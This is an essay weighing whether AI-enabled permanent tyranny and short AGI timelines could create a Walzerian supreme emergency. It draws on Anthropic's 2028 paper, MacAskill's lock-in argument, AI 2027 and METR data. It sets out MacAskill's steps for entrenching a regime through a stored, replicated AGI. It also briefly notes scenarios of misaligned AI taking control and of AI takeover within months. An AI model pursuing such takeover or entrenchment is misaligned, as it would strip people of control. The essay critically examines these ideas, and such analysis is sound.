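A country that loses its primacy may win it back, and a conquered people may outlast its conquerors, as the Poles did. Some people who fear a Chinese lead in AI think this would stop being true, because AI could keep an authoritarian government in power permanently. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028*, a paper on what might happen if China caught up. The paper is mostly about repression and the balance of power. The idea that the repression might never end comes from other sources, chiefly philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future.

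### The two scenarios

Anthropic expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by about 2028, and describes two scenarios for the competition at that point.

| | The United States has a large lead | China is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away | Chinese models trail by a few months |
| Use | AI spreads quickly through American industry | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster |
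| World market | Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Security | Cyber defences improve, and the American lead deters aggression | Chinese hackers get further into the infrastructure of most countries |

Anthropic warns in its introduction that China might overtake the United States, but in the second scenario China is still slightly behind. The company therefore describes in detail the loss of an American lead, which is less alarming than a Chinese lead. It assumes that China would make up the difference by adopting AI faster. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that electricity took decades to change armies.

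Anthropic recommends ordinary policies. It wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It wants action against "distillation attacks", in which a lab opens thousands of fraudulent accounts, collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It also wants Washington to promote American AI abroad. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead.

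Anthropic argues that repression has always been limited by rulers' need for people to watch, arrest and punish others, and that powerful AI "may remove that dependency". It points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition with biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to China's sales of such tools to other autocrats. Anthropic also expects AI to shift the military balance. A government could deploy a new AI capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, "in weeks, not years", and a lead in AI would bring leads in chips, biotechnology and materials.

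Anthropic writes that AI could "cement" authoritarianism and calls its second scenario an "authoritarian triumph", but it does not claim that Chinese rule would be permanent, or that the United States or any other democracy would cease to exist. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won conclusively. When it talks about locking something in, it means an American lead or American infrastructure. Most of the losses in the second scenario are of markets, influence and military advantage, and these do not meet the nature condition. The repression is more serious, but it would fall first on people whom the Chinese Communist Party already governs.

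Anthropic would profit from nearly everything it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its models from copying, and export promotion helps it win customers. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai made a similar criticism of a later policy essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ding accuses the company of a strategy to "not quite manufacture a state of emergency but strategically deploy one". That is a fair criticism of the paper's tone and its emphasis on urgency, but less so of its recommendations, which a government could adopt as routine trade enforcement. Ding's better objection is that Anthropic makes "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

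Amodei had gone much further four months earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he worries about surveillance and repression that people would find "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". If only one country's military controlled the most powerful AI, he writes, other countries would be outsmarted at every turn, as in "a war between humans and mice". He thinks the two dangers together could lead to a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and says it is an "existential imperative" to keep the party from taking the lead. That outcome could meet the nature condition, but Amodei says little about why such a regime would last.

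### How a regime might become permanent

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. A permanent dictatorship is the extreme case of lock-in, which they define broadly as a point after which the long-run future of some feature of the world is much less uncertain. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

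A dictator depends on people who can refuse to carry out his orders. In October 1989 the East German security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig, and that December the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising. Both regimes soon fell. AI systems that ran the police and the army would have no relatives among the protesters, and they would refuse orders only if someone had built them to.

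The second problem is that rulers die and their successors want different things. Stalin's heirs denounced him within three years of his death. MacAskill describes how a government might use AGI to avoid this:

1. It writes down the order it wants to preserve, and trains an AGI to understand that order and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It puts this AGI in charge of the country, or builds all military and police systems to obey the same rules and to stop anyone from building systems that don't.
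3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time and uses it to check whether newer systems have drifted from their purpose.

A church or a party can keep its founder's writings but has to rely on later people to interpret them, whereas a stored AGI could be asked directly and would give the same answer it would have given on the first day. MacAskill also imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind, or train a close imitation of it, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A government that could choose the next generation's preferences might not need much surveillance, because its subjects would never want to rebel.

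The third problem is that outsiders can bring a regime down. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, and foreign examples and competition helped to end Soviet rule. A regime that had defeated or absorbed every rival would face no such threats. MacAskill adds that a country could be just as secure without ruling the world if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could ever conquer it. New inventions also upset old regimes, but he expects invention to slow once a civilisation has discovered most of what there is to discover.

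Rulers would not need all of this at once. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can secure its power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If it had a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, it would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If it could also halve the risk each period, it would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. A regime with a steady 2 percent chance of falling each year has roughly one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. The argument depends more on whether a regime can keep reducing its risk of falling than on how strong it is at the start.

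### What irreversibility adds to the emergency claim

Primoratz ranks enslavement below extermination partly because it can end, and he sets extermination and expulsion apart for their "enormity and finality". Lock-in would give enslavement the finality it has always lacked, because people under a locked-in regime could not expect a revolt, a foreign army or a reforming successor to free them or their grandchildren.

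A defender of the emergency claim can also use what Primoratz writes about expulsion. Most of an expelled people may survive, and some have returned home. The Soviet government deported the Chechens to Central Asia in 1944 and let them return from 1957. Primoratz still counts expulsion because of what it does to a people's way of life, and he approves of Walzer's account of why that loss is so terrible. Walzer borrows Edmund Burke's idea that a political community is a partnership between the living, their ancestors and their descendants, and says that when it ends we face "the disappearance of people like us".

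A regime that chose what the next generation believed would break that partnership more completely than deportation usually does. The Chechens deported to Kazakhstan, for example, could still raise their children as Chechens. If Primoratz counts the loss of a homeland because of what it does to a people's continuity, he seems to have no reason to exclude this. The argument gives the emergency claim a ground it lacked in 1940 and 1949. It requires that the regime be permanent, be bad enough, and rule the community said to be in danger, but it doesn't require mass killing or a comparison with the Nazis.

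### A forecast without a precedent

No government has ever been permanent, but MacAskill argues that history could still settle, just as a roulette ball always lands in a slot after an unpredictable spin. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change. However, we know that a roulette wheel will stop because we know about friction, whereas MacAskill expects history to settle because of technologies that nobody has built. He is "not confident" that the events he describes will occur and thinks only that they are fairly likely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" first among the possible results of AGI, a scenario in which progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

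The plan also begins with a hard technical step, because the rulers have to build an AGI that reliably pursues their goals, even as it learns. If they fail, they may lose power to the system they built. That would be a disaster, but it could start in any careless country, including the one trying to stay ahead.

Evidence from existing surveillance states also suggests that AI-based control would not run smoothly. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system for predicting disloyalty can accuse fewer innocent people only by missing more real threats. Suppose that software with 99 percent accuracy scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably find all ten, but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police waste time and make enemies if they pursue everyone flagged, but miss real opponents if they raise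 the threshold for suspicion. Citizens also learn to avoid the signals that the software looks for, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

Their main example is the health code that Chinese authorities used during the covid pandemic, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned some bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Abuses like this angered the public, and after demonstrations in many cities that November the government abruptly dropped most of its controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that better AI will not solve the problem, because real threats will always be rare and people will always adapt.

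They are persuasive about the tools that governments have now. But the arithmetic depends on the error rate, and at 99.999 percent accuracy the same scan would flag about ten innocent people. More importantly, a regime with armed machines that obey it might not have to predict anything, because it could wait for a protest and crush it. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Iran's street cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Rulers have long hired foreigners to put down protests because they are less likely to sympathise with the crowd, and armed robots would not sympathise at all.

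In the October 2026 Journal of Democracy, Lian argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. Anthropic and MacAskill expect AI to remove this limit. They and Lian disagree about whether machines will replace the henchmen, and no government has yet replaced its police or army with machines.

A defender of the lock-in argument can fairly say that the lack of a precedent proves little, since nobody has had the technology before, and that if lock-in succeeded once, it might be too late to learn from it. That is a reason to take lock-in seriously and watch for it. But Walzer allows leaders to wager without certainty only when a danger is already imminent, and a forecast about future technology does not show imminence.

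### Permanent but mild

Even if the forecast is right and a regime does become permanent, it might be fairly mild. Beijing might approve every country's head of government and forbid certain parties, while people keep their homes, families, languages and religions, and most grow richer. On Primoratz's view, losing independence in this way would not be a moral disaster. If it isn't one in the first year, another thousand years of the same treatment would not obviously make it one, because permanence makes an atrocity worse but cannot turn a serious political injustice into slavery.

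One reply is that a government nobody can remove has little reason to stay mild. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become dictators of the world are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Such rulers would not have to answer critics or even hear them. People living under ordinary tyrannies have been able to wait for a bad ruler to die, but here they might wait for ever. This is a strong reply, but it concerns the risk of a later atrocity. When deciding whether to act, people would be comparing a mild regime that might turn cruel with whatever they would have to do to prevent it.

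Republican thinkers have also long argued that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because he depends on the master's good will. On this view, permanent domination is slavery even if the rulers are gentle. But by that standard, everyone who lives under a dictatorship today, from Belarus to North Korea, is also a slave. Walzer did not think every unfree country was in a supreme emergency. The exemption is believable because such emergencies are rare, and they would not be rare if a large part of the world's population were living in one.

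The defender can answer more precisely by using Walzer's idea of "ongoingness". A mild but lasting regime that left families, schools and churches alone would not end a community's way of life, but one that used AI to shape what everyone believed might, even without much violence. Amodei fears that personalised AI agents, talking to people over years, could in effect brainwash most of a population into any ideology. A permanent regime could therefore satisfy Walzer's nature condition if it controlled how people thought as well as who governed them. Primoratz's list would still exclude such a regime unless he accepted the argument from continuity.

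### Whose rule would last

Amodei thinks that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" within China. If so, it does not depend on which country leads in AI. In Anthropic's better scenario, China matches the United States' 2028 AI capabilities a year or two later. An American lead would then only delay the Chinese Communist Party's access to the tools of automated repression, unless chip controls or American pressure limited how it used them. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange that Amodei uses China's autocracy to justify arming the United States while conceding that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

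Amodei could answer that the party would export its system. China already exports surveillance tools, but the buyers are governments that want to repress their own people. To impose permanent rule on an unwilling democracy, China would need a decisive strategic advantage, which Fearon's arguments about nuclear weapons make doubtful. Chinese citizens, above all the Uyghurs, have the strongest claim to be facing an emergency of this kind. Their danger comes from their own government, and it would remain even if another country had better AI.

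The theory of lock-in also applies to the United States. MacAskill treats American and Chinese hegemony after superintelligence as the same type of event, and either could shape the long-term future. He uses the American constitution to illustrate how AI systems could be checked against their original. Instead of asking the Supreme Court what the constitution means, he says, people could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. But Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped to write protected slavery. Americans abolished slavery by amending the constitution after a civil war, and an AI loyal to the founders' compromises might have obstructed that change. MacAskill warns more generally that people who can design their successors may lock in the moral errors of their own time.

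Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, reaches a similar conclusion from current politics. He asks why an American victory would not be worrying in a different way, even if a Chinese one would be especially worrying. He also thinks the race itself is dangerous, because the losing side might take extreme measures to escape subjugation. Belief in lock-in makes this danger worse, because a government that expects defeat to be permanent has much less reason to accept it than one that can plan for the next contest. Wright favours talks with China, leading eventually to some international governance of AI.

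Amodei concedes much of this. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, democracies second, and AI companies, including his own, last. He warns that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government might get around the safeguards that stop armies from turning on citizens. He compares AI in democratic hands to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

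One argument for an American lead is that its risks are smaller. An American president faces elections, courts, state governments and a free press, while the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party faces none of them. Anthropic asks for a lead of a year or two, not world rule. A democracy could also decide in advance which orders its military AI must refuse. These are good reasons to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But American voters and courts mainly protect Americans, and automation would remove safeguards in every country, including soldiers' refusal of unlawful orders. If permanent rule is the danger, governments should want limits on automated police and armies everywhere, which staying ahead of China will not provide.

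### Future people and a particular community

MacAskill's essay contributes to longtermism, the view that what we do now matters morally in large part because of its effects on the distant future. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how good the long-term future will be. If he is right, preventing a bad lock-in could matter more than almost anything else.

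Walzer's doctrine doesn't suit this kind of reasoning. He calls supreme emergency "a communitarian doctrine", and it concerns people who share a particular history and way of life. Suppose a government counted all the people who might ever live and arrived at a trillion. An act that reduced the chance of permanent tyranny by one in a million would then spare a million people on average. The government could use this calculation to justify killing many thousands of civilians for a change in the odds too small for anyone to detect. Walzer distrusted such calculations even when they involved modest numbers of living people.

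But the defender can make the case without adding up the population of the far future. Burke's partnership already includes a community's unborn members, so Walzer can count the loss to its children and grandchildren. A worldwide tyranny would also threaten many peoples at once, which Primoratz regards as a stronger case than a threat to one, provided the tyranny amounted to enslavement.

This narrower argument requires a regime that would last for several generations, which is more plausible than a permanent one. The danger also has closer historical precedents. Slavery in what became the United States lasted for nearly 250 years, and most of the people who suffered it died enslaved. Primoratz would still rank it below extermination, in part because the descendants of the enslaved became free. Anyone who thinks this gives too little weight to those who were never freed can doubt his ranking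 without relying on any forecast about AI.

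## The AI 2027 forecast and the imminence condition

Permanent foreign rule, however terrible, is a supreme emergency only if it is also imminent. Most arguments that it is imminent start from a forecast that AGI or superintelligence will arrive within a few years. The best-known such forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes month by month how machines might surpass human intelligence before the end of 2027.

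### What the scenario predicted

In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to write its code and then to do its research, so each system helps to build a better one. An invented Chinese company, DeepCent, trails by about six months. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for chips. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing with a system that does not share its makers' goals, and people lose control of the future. In the other, OpenBrain slows down in time to fix the problem.

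Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and his coauthors wrote that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Enough readers missed this difference that the coauthors added a note about it that November. For example, if 2027 had a 20 percent chance and every other year had a lower one, 2027 would be the most likely year, but AGI would still probably not arrive that year.

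The AI 2027 forecasters do not support the emergency claim. In their scenario, the danger comes from the AI itself, which an American company builds. By November 2026 they wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But someone who wants the United States to hurry can still cite their dates while ignoring their advice.

### How the dates have moved

The forecasters, who now work as the AI Futures Project, have revised their dates several times. Their forecasts use three milestones. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating" AI beats the best human experts at virtually everything, and is what the group usually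 means by AGI.

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder by late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all of them); 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

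*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is the source for the April 2026 change, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the November one. The rows use different milestones, so they do not form a single series, but the dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also compared the story with events and judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. The story was right that AI would automate much of coding in early 2026, and about how far behind China would be, which the group now put at about seven months. It was wrong about the Chinese government, which, as far as the group could tell, had not merged its AI projects or made computing power a top priority. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by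 an amount that the story does not reach until five months later.

AI 2027's mistake about Beijing matters more to the claim of a supreme emergency than its error about the pace of AI progress. In the scenario, China becomes a serious competitor because its leaders decide to make it one, and a forecast of how fast American laboratories improve their models doesn't show when they will decide this.

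### Measurements and forecasts in November 2026

For several years the standard evidence on timelines was a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who on average gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly. The survey now mainly records what experts believed before AI agents could complete long tasks by themselves, an ability researchers can now measure directly.

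METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

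Forecasters have tended to expect slower progress than this. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, guessed in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that guess much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Starting from 12 hours, the time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 30 months if it doubled every four months, or in nearly four years if it doubled every six.

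Models have improved less at work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a surprise attack on another country's nuclear forces is closer to this kind of work than to fixing software, because, as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse it.

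The most alarming measurement came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had estimated less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November, even with the most aggressive version of its model.

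METR acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion for its own purposes. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, and the company said in an early version of its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment of November 10 in which the company determined that it had done so. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document published the day before said that its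 newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. It is sensible to take precautions before a danger arrives, and a company that tightens its safeguards because of an expectation harms nobody if the expectation is wrong, but a government that sets aside moral limits for the same reason may already have killed people by the time it discovers its mistake.

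Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on November 27, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They disagree mostly about whether AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data could keep finding better methods long enough to make enormous gains.

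Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Machines might become superb at improving AI and still lack the data to master other work, such as running a factory or commanding an army, and METR's findings are not evidence against that possibility. The findings make it considerably more likely that AI research will be automated early, but a conclusion about national survival requires several more steps.

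### What imminence is for

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan says the obvious explanation for why a threat's closeness matters is that it affects the evidence that harm will follow. An attack that is under way or about to begin is very strong evidence, and a speculative threat is not. When the danger is far off, people also find it hard to know whether violence is necessary or proportionate. Without these reasons, it may seem odd that closeness matters at all, since a certain death next year is worse than a possible death tomorrow.

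McMahan gives two further explanations from domestic law. Someone who fears a future attack is supposed to go to the police, and may use force only when there is no time for that. Waiting also gives the would-be attacker every opportunity to change their mind.

These reasons usually favour waiting, but not always. McMahan imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy promises to kill the patient then, and the patient finds the plan in the enemy's diary. The enemy convinces the police that the patient is deluded, and only one hospital can keep the patient alive. The attack is not imminent in the ordinary sense, but McMahan thinks the patient may kill the enemy now if there is no other escape.

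McMahan's story is a good model for the fear that AI could leave a country unable to defend itself. But McMahan put a lot of evidence into the story to make early killing acceptable. The enemy has announced the plan and written it down, and the patient has tried every alternative. The patient also kills the person planning the murder, whereas a supreme emergency is supposed to justify harming people who have done nothing.

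### Closeness in time and the last chance to act

The classic legal standard comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster. After British forces burned the steamer *Caroline* in American waters in 1837, he wrote that a state pleading self-defence must show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Modern writers disagree about whether timing ("instant") or the lack of alternatives ("no choice of means") matters more.

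*Just Strike* (Huntsman 2018), a thesis by a US Air Force major, illustrates the disagreement over what "imminent" means with a soldier in Afghanistan who sees a man digging beside a road that military convoys use. The soldier thinks the man is planting a bomb, but no convoy is coming. British, French and German forces take "imminent" to mean immediate, so their soldiers may not fire in self-defence. An American soldier may, because American rules allow force against "hostile intent".

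Huntsman prefers to define a threat as imminent when the defender has reached the last window of opportunity and must either strike or prepare to suffer the attack. He also requires that an unjust aggressor be poised to attack, which resembles Walzer's separate three-part test for striking first. A closing window is not enough, because a country can lose its last chance to stop a neighbour who never meant it any harm.

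If imminence means closeness in time, the emergency claim fails on the evidence from late 2026. Even Kokotajlo expected the decisive technology to be months away, and no rival was preparing to attack anyone with it. The claim is more plausible if imminence means the last chance to act, a reading that also fits Walzer's remark about other means of fighting and winning.

That reading can also loosen the condition until it no longer restricts anything. In its September 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration declared, "We must adapt the concept of imminent threat", and defended action even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. McMahan reports that the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan replied that the administration was denying that imminence mattered, not revising the idea. Vice President Cheney came close to admitting this a year later, when he mocked critics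 who said the threat from Iraq had not been imminent. "Since when have terrorists and tyrants announced their intentions", he asked.

Ferzan's point suggests testing any new definition of imminence by asking whether a government applying it would ever have to wait. Kuiken's advice to assume at all times that China may be about to pull ahead fails this test. The last-chance reading passes if whoever applies it can say which opportunity is about to disappear, roughly when, and why nothing can be done later.

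### Four dates that short timelines run together

A short timeline is a forecast of when someone will build AGI. An emergency depends on when other countries can no longer protect themselves. Getting from one to the other requires four separate dates:

1. The rival reaches AGI.
2. The rival turns it into usable military power.
3. The rival decides to use that power against others.
4. Other countries have no remedy left.

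Published forecasts are little help even in estimating when a rival will reach AGI, because they predict when the first developer will, and most forecasters expect that to be an American company. METR's evidence of acceleration also comes from an American company. If AI is doubling Anthropic's pace, a seven-month lead equals about fourteen months of progress at the old rate, so a Chinese competitor without the same help would be falling further behind. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model. Theft would let the rival reach AGI sooner, but a country that stole the leader's system would only have caught up, and would need something more to take the lead.

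How long AGI takes to become military power depends on the weapon. A system that finds flaws in software could be useful at once, but a fleet of drones would take time to build. Fearon and Stokes expect this stage to be slow, while Anthropic expects parts of it to take weeks.

Nobody can tell from a graph of AI progress when a rival state will decide to attack, because that decision depends on what its leaders want and fear. They may never decide to attack. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not use them to conquer anyone.

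A country can lose every remedy against a rival before the rival decides to attack. It then depends on the rival's restraint, even if the rival has no plans against it. Short-timeline arguments are persuasive largely because of this possibility. It also means that the deadline for acting is the loss of the last remedy, which could come well before or well after the arrival of AGI.

### An invented example

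Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a rival will reach AGI 36 months from now, and that a country needs 30 months to put in place the countermeasures that would keep it safe, such as new submarines and separate command networks. If the rival needs 24 months to turn AGI into military power, it will have that power in month 60, and the country must start on its countermeasures by month 30. If the rival needs only 3 months, it will have that power in month 39, and the country must start by month 9.

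Countermeasures can start no later than the month AGI arrives, plus the time the rival needs to turn AGI into power, minus the time the countermeasures take.

| AGI arrives | Time to convert it into power | Rival has the power | Last month to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 36 | 24 months | Month 60 | Month 30 |
| Month 36 | 3 months | Month 39 | Month 9 |
| Month 15 | 24 months | Month 39 | Month 9 |
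| Month 15 | 3 months | Month 18 | A year ago |

Cutting 21 months from either the time until AGI arrives or the time an army would then need to use it brings the deadline for government action forward by 21 months. Forecasters have built elaborate models of when AGI will arrive, but there are no comparable models of how long an army would take to use it. Two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2027 could still disagree by years about when a government must act, because they expect military adoption to take different lengths of time.

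The time that countermeasures take matters just as much, and governments have some control over it. Fearon suggests moving missile launchers at random and sending orders in paper codes, among other measures, and a determined government could probably arrange these in a few months. If good enough countermeasures took 3 months, the deadline would be month 36 even with the fast conversion. A country can also shorten its response by doing the slow parts early, such as ordering equipment before it is sure of needing it.

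A deadline for starting countermeasures is not itself an emergency, because until month 9 the threatened country still has lawful means of protecting itself, and Walzer's own condition rules out forbidden means while lawful ones remain. An emergency could begin only after that, if the government had not started countermeasures in time and no faster lawful means would work. Anyone who says the emergency exists today is therefore claiming that the deadline has already passed, which is a much stronger claim than that AGI is coming soon.

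### Whether the window could close early

There is a serious argument for the bolder claim. Erdil, who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen soon, describes one as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. The same AI systems would also help turn discoveries into weapons faster, starting with cyberweapons, which need no factory. The defenders would have weaker AI and would still depend on shipyards, budgets and legislatures. Because they would need a long time to respond to a rival that could arm quickly, their last chance to act could come years before anything alarming happened in public.

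The warning might also come too late to use. AI companies run their strongest systems internally before releasing them, and METR's report shows how much relevant evidence they can keep private. A Chinese laboratory would presumably reveal even less. A government that waited for proof might, like McMahan's patient on the eighth day, get it too late to act.

Many well-informed people take the forecast's rapid pace seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Like Kokotajlo, Christiano wants a pause. Both think AI itself is a nearer danger than a rival state, so a government that raced because of their forecasts would hasten the danger they fear.

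The argument from speed is a strong reason to start countermeasures now, since starting early does little harm compared with starting too late. It is much weaker support for the claim that lawful countermeasures are already useless. The predicted intelligence explosion would probably begin in an American company, and Fearon notes that a country only a few months behind could defend itself with nearly equivalent AI. If a government had too little time for any defensive measure to work, it would also need to explain how a forbidden one could work faster.

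### Whether a moving date can suspend moral limits

Critics can also object that the forecast date keeps changing. Suppose that in April 2025 a government had treated 2027 as its deadline and done something that only a supreme emergency could justify. By that December, Kokotajlo did not expect even an automated coder until late 2029. Eleven months later, 2027 was again the favoured date. The victims' rights cannot have lapsed, returned and lapsed again as the forecast changed.

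Forecasters can fairly reply that good forecasters change their minds. A weather service that never revised a hurricane's expected landfall would be useless, and nobody concludes from its revisions that the hurricane isn't real. Kokotajlo and the others warned that they would update in both directions, and they published their reasons each time. The 2026 revisions mostly moved the dates earlier, so anyone who dismissed the danger in December 2025 because the date had moved later did so too soon.

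Forecasts of a hurricane converge as it approaches, but in November 2026 informed people still disagreed by more than a decade about when full automation would arrive. The AI Futures Project used several methods that gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but they agreed partly because most of them depended on the same few sources, above all METR's estimate for one company and that company's surveys of its own staff. The AI Futures Project says METR's report influenced it more than anything else. Another such report could move the date by another year in either direction.

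Patel's two guests agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either figure called for a serious plan. They are right that a 20 or 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 justifies a lot of preparation, but neither would satisfy the jury in Walzer's capital trial, even leaving aside the question of what China would do. How probable a danger must be to justify an action depends partly on whether the government can reverse that action. If the forecast slips by two years, a government can cancel an order for submarine equipment and lose only money, but it cannot bring back people it killed to meet the earlier date.

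## The Six-Day War and the test of sufficient threat

A government that fears a future attack may want to strike first while it still can. Walzer discusses this problem in a chapter called "Anticipations", well before he turns to supreme emergencies. He proposes a test, which he calls sufficient threat, for when a state may start a war against an enemy that has not yet attacked it. He develops the test through two cases. He thinks the powers allied against France should not have fought the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701, and he defends Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967.

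Walzer places the reasons for striking first on a spectrum. Preventive war, which a government freely chooses in response to a distant danger, is at one end. Daniel Webster's rule is at the other, and it requires a necessity that leaves no moment for deliberation. Walzer compares acting under this rule to throwing up one's arms just before a blow lands. He thinks it permits almost nothing, since even a brazen aggressor would hardly expect a victim to stand still. Governments often agonise for days or weeks over whether war is coming, and Walzer wants a rule for that period.

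### A war over the balance of power

In 1700 the king of Spain died childless, and his throne went to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had spent decades trying to take territory from his neighbours, and he now refused to rule out Anjou becoming king of France as well. An alliance led by Britain went to war to stop Louis.

The allies were defending the balance of power, the idea that Europe is free only while no state can dominate the others. Francis Bacon had advised rulers a century earlier to watch for any neighbour that grew more able to hurt them, even by expanding its trade, and to fight it without waiting for the first blow. Walzer reduces the case for such wars to two steps:

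1. The balance of power protects the liberties of Europe, so it is worth defending even at some cost.
2. Fighting early, before the balance tips, greatly reduces that cost. Waiting does not avoid war, unless one gives up liberty, but only leads to a larger war at worse odds.

Both steps are utilitarian, and Walzer finds them plausible. But he thinks a utilitarian could just as plausibly reply that power is always shifting, so governments that accept this argument will keep going to war. Edmund Burke complained in 1760 that the balance of power had caused "innumerable and fruitless wars". On this view everyone would do better to wait until a strong state abuses its strength. Walzer doesn't rely on this reply either, because nobody could make the calculation. To learn whether preventive wars are worth fighting, governments would have to fight some, leave others unfought and compare the results.

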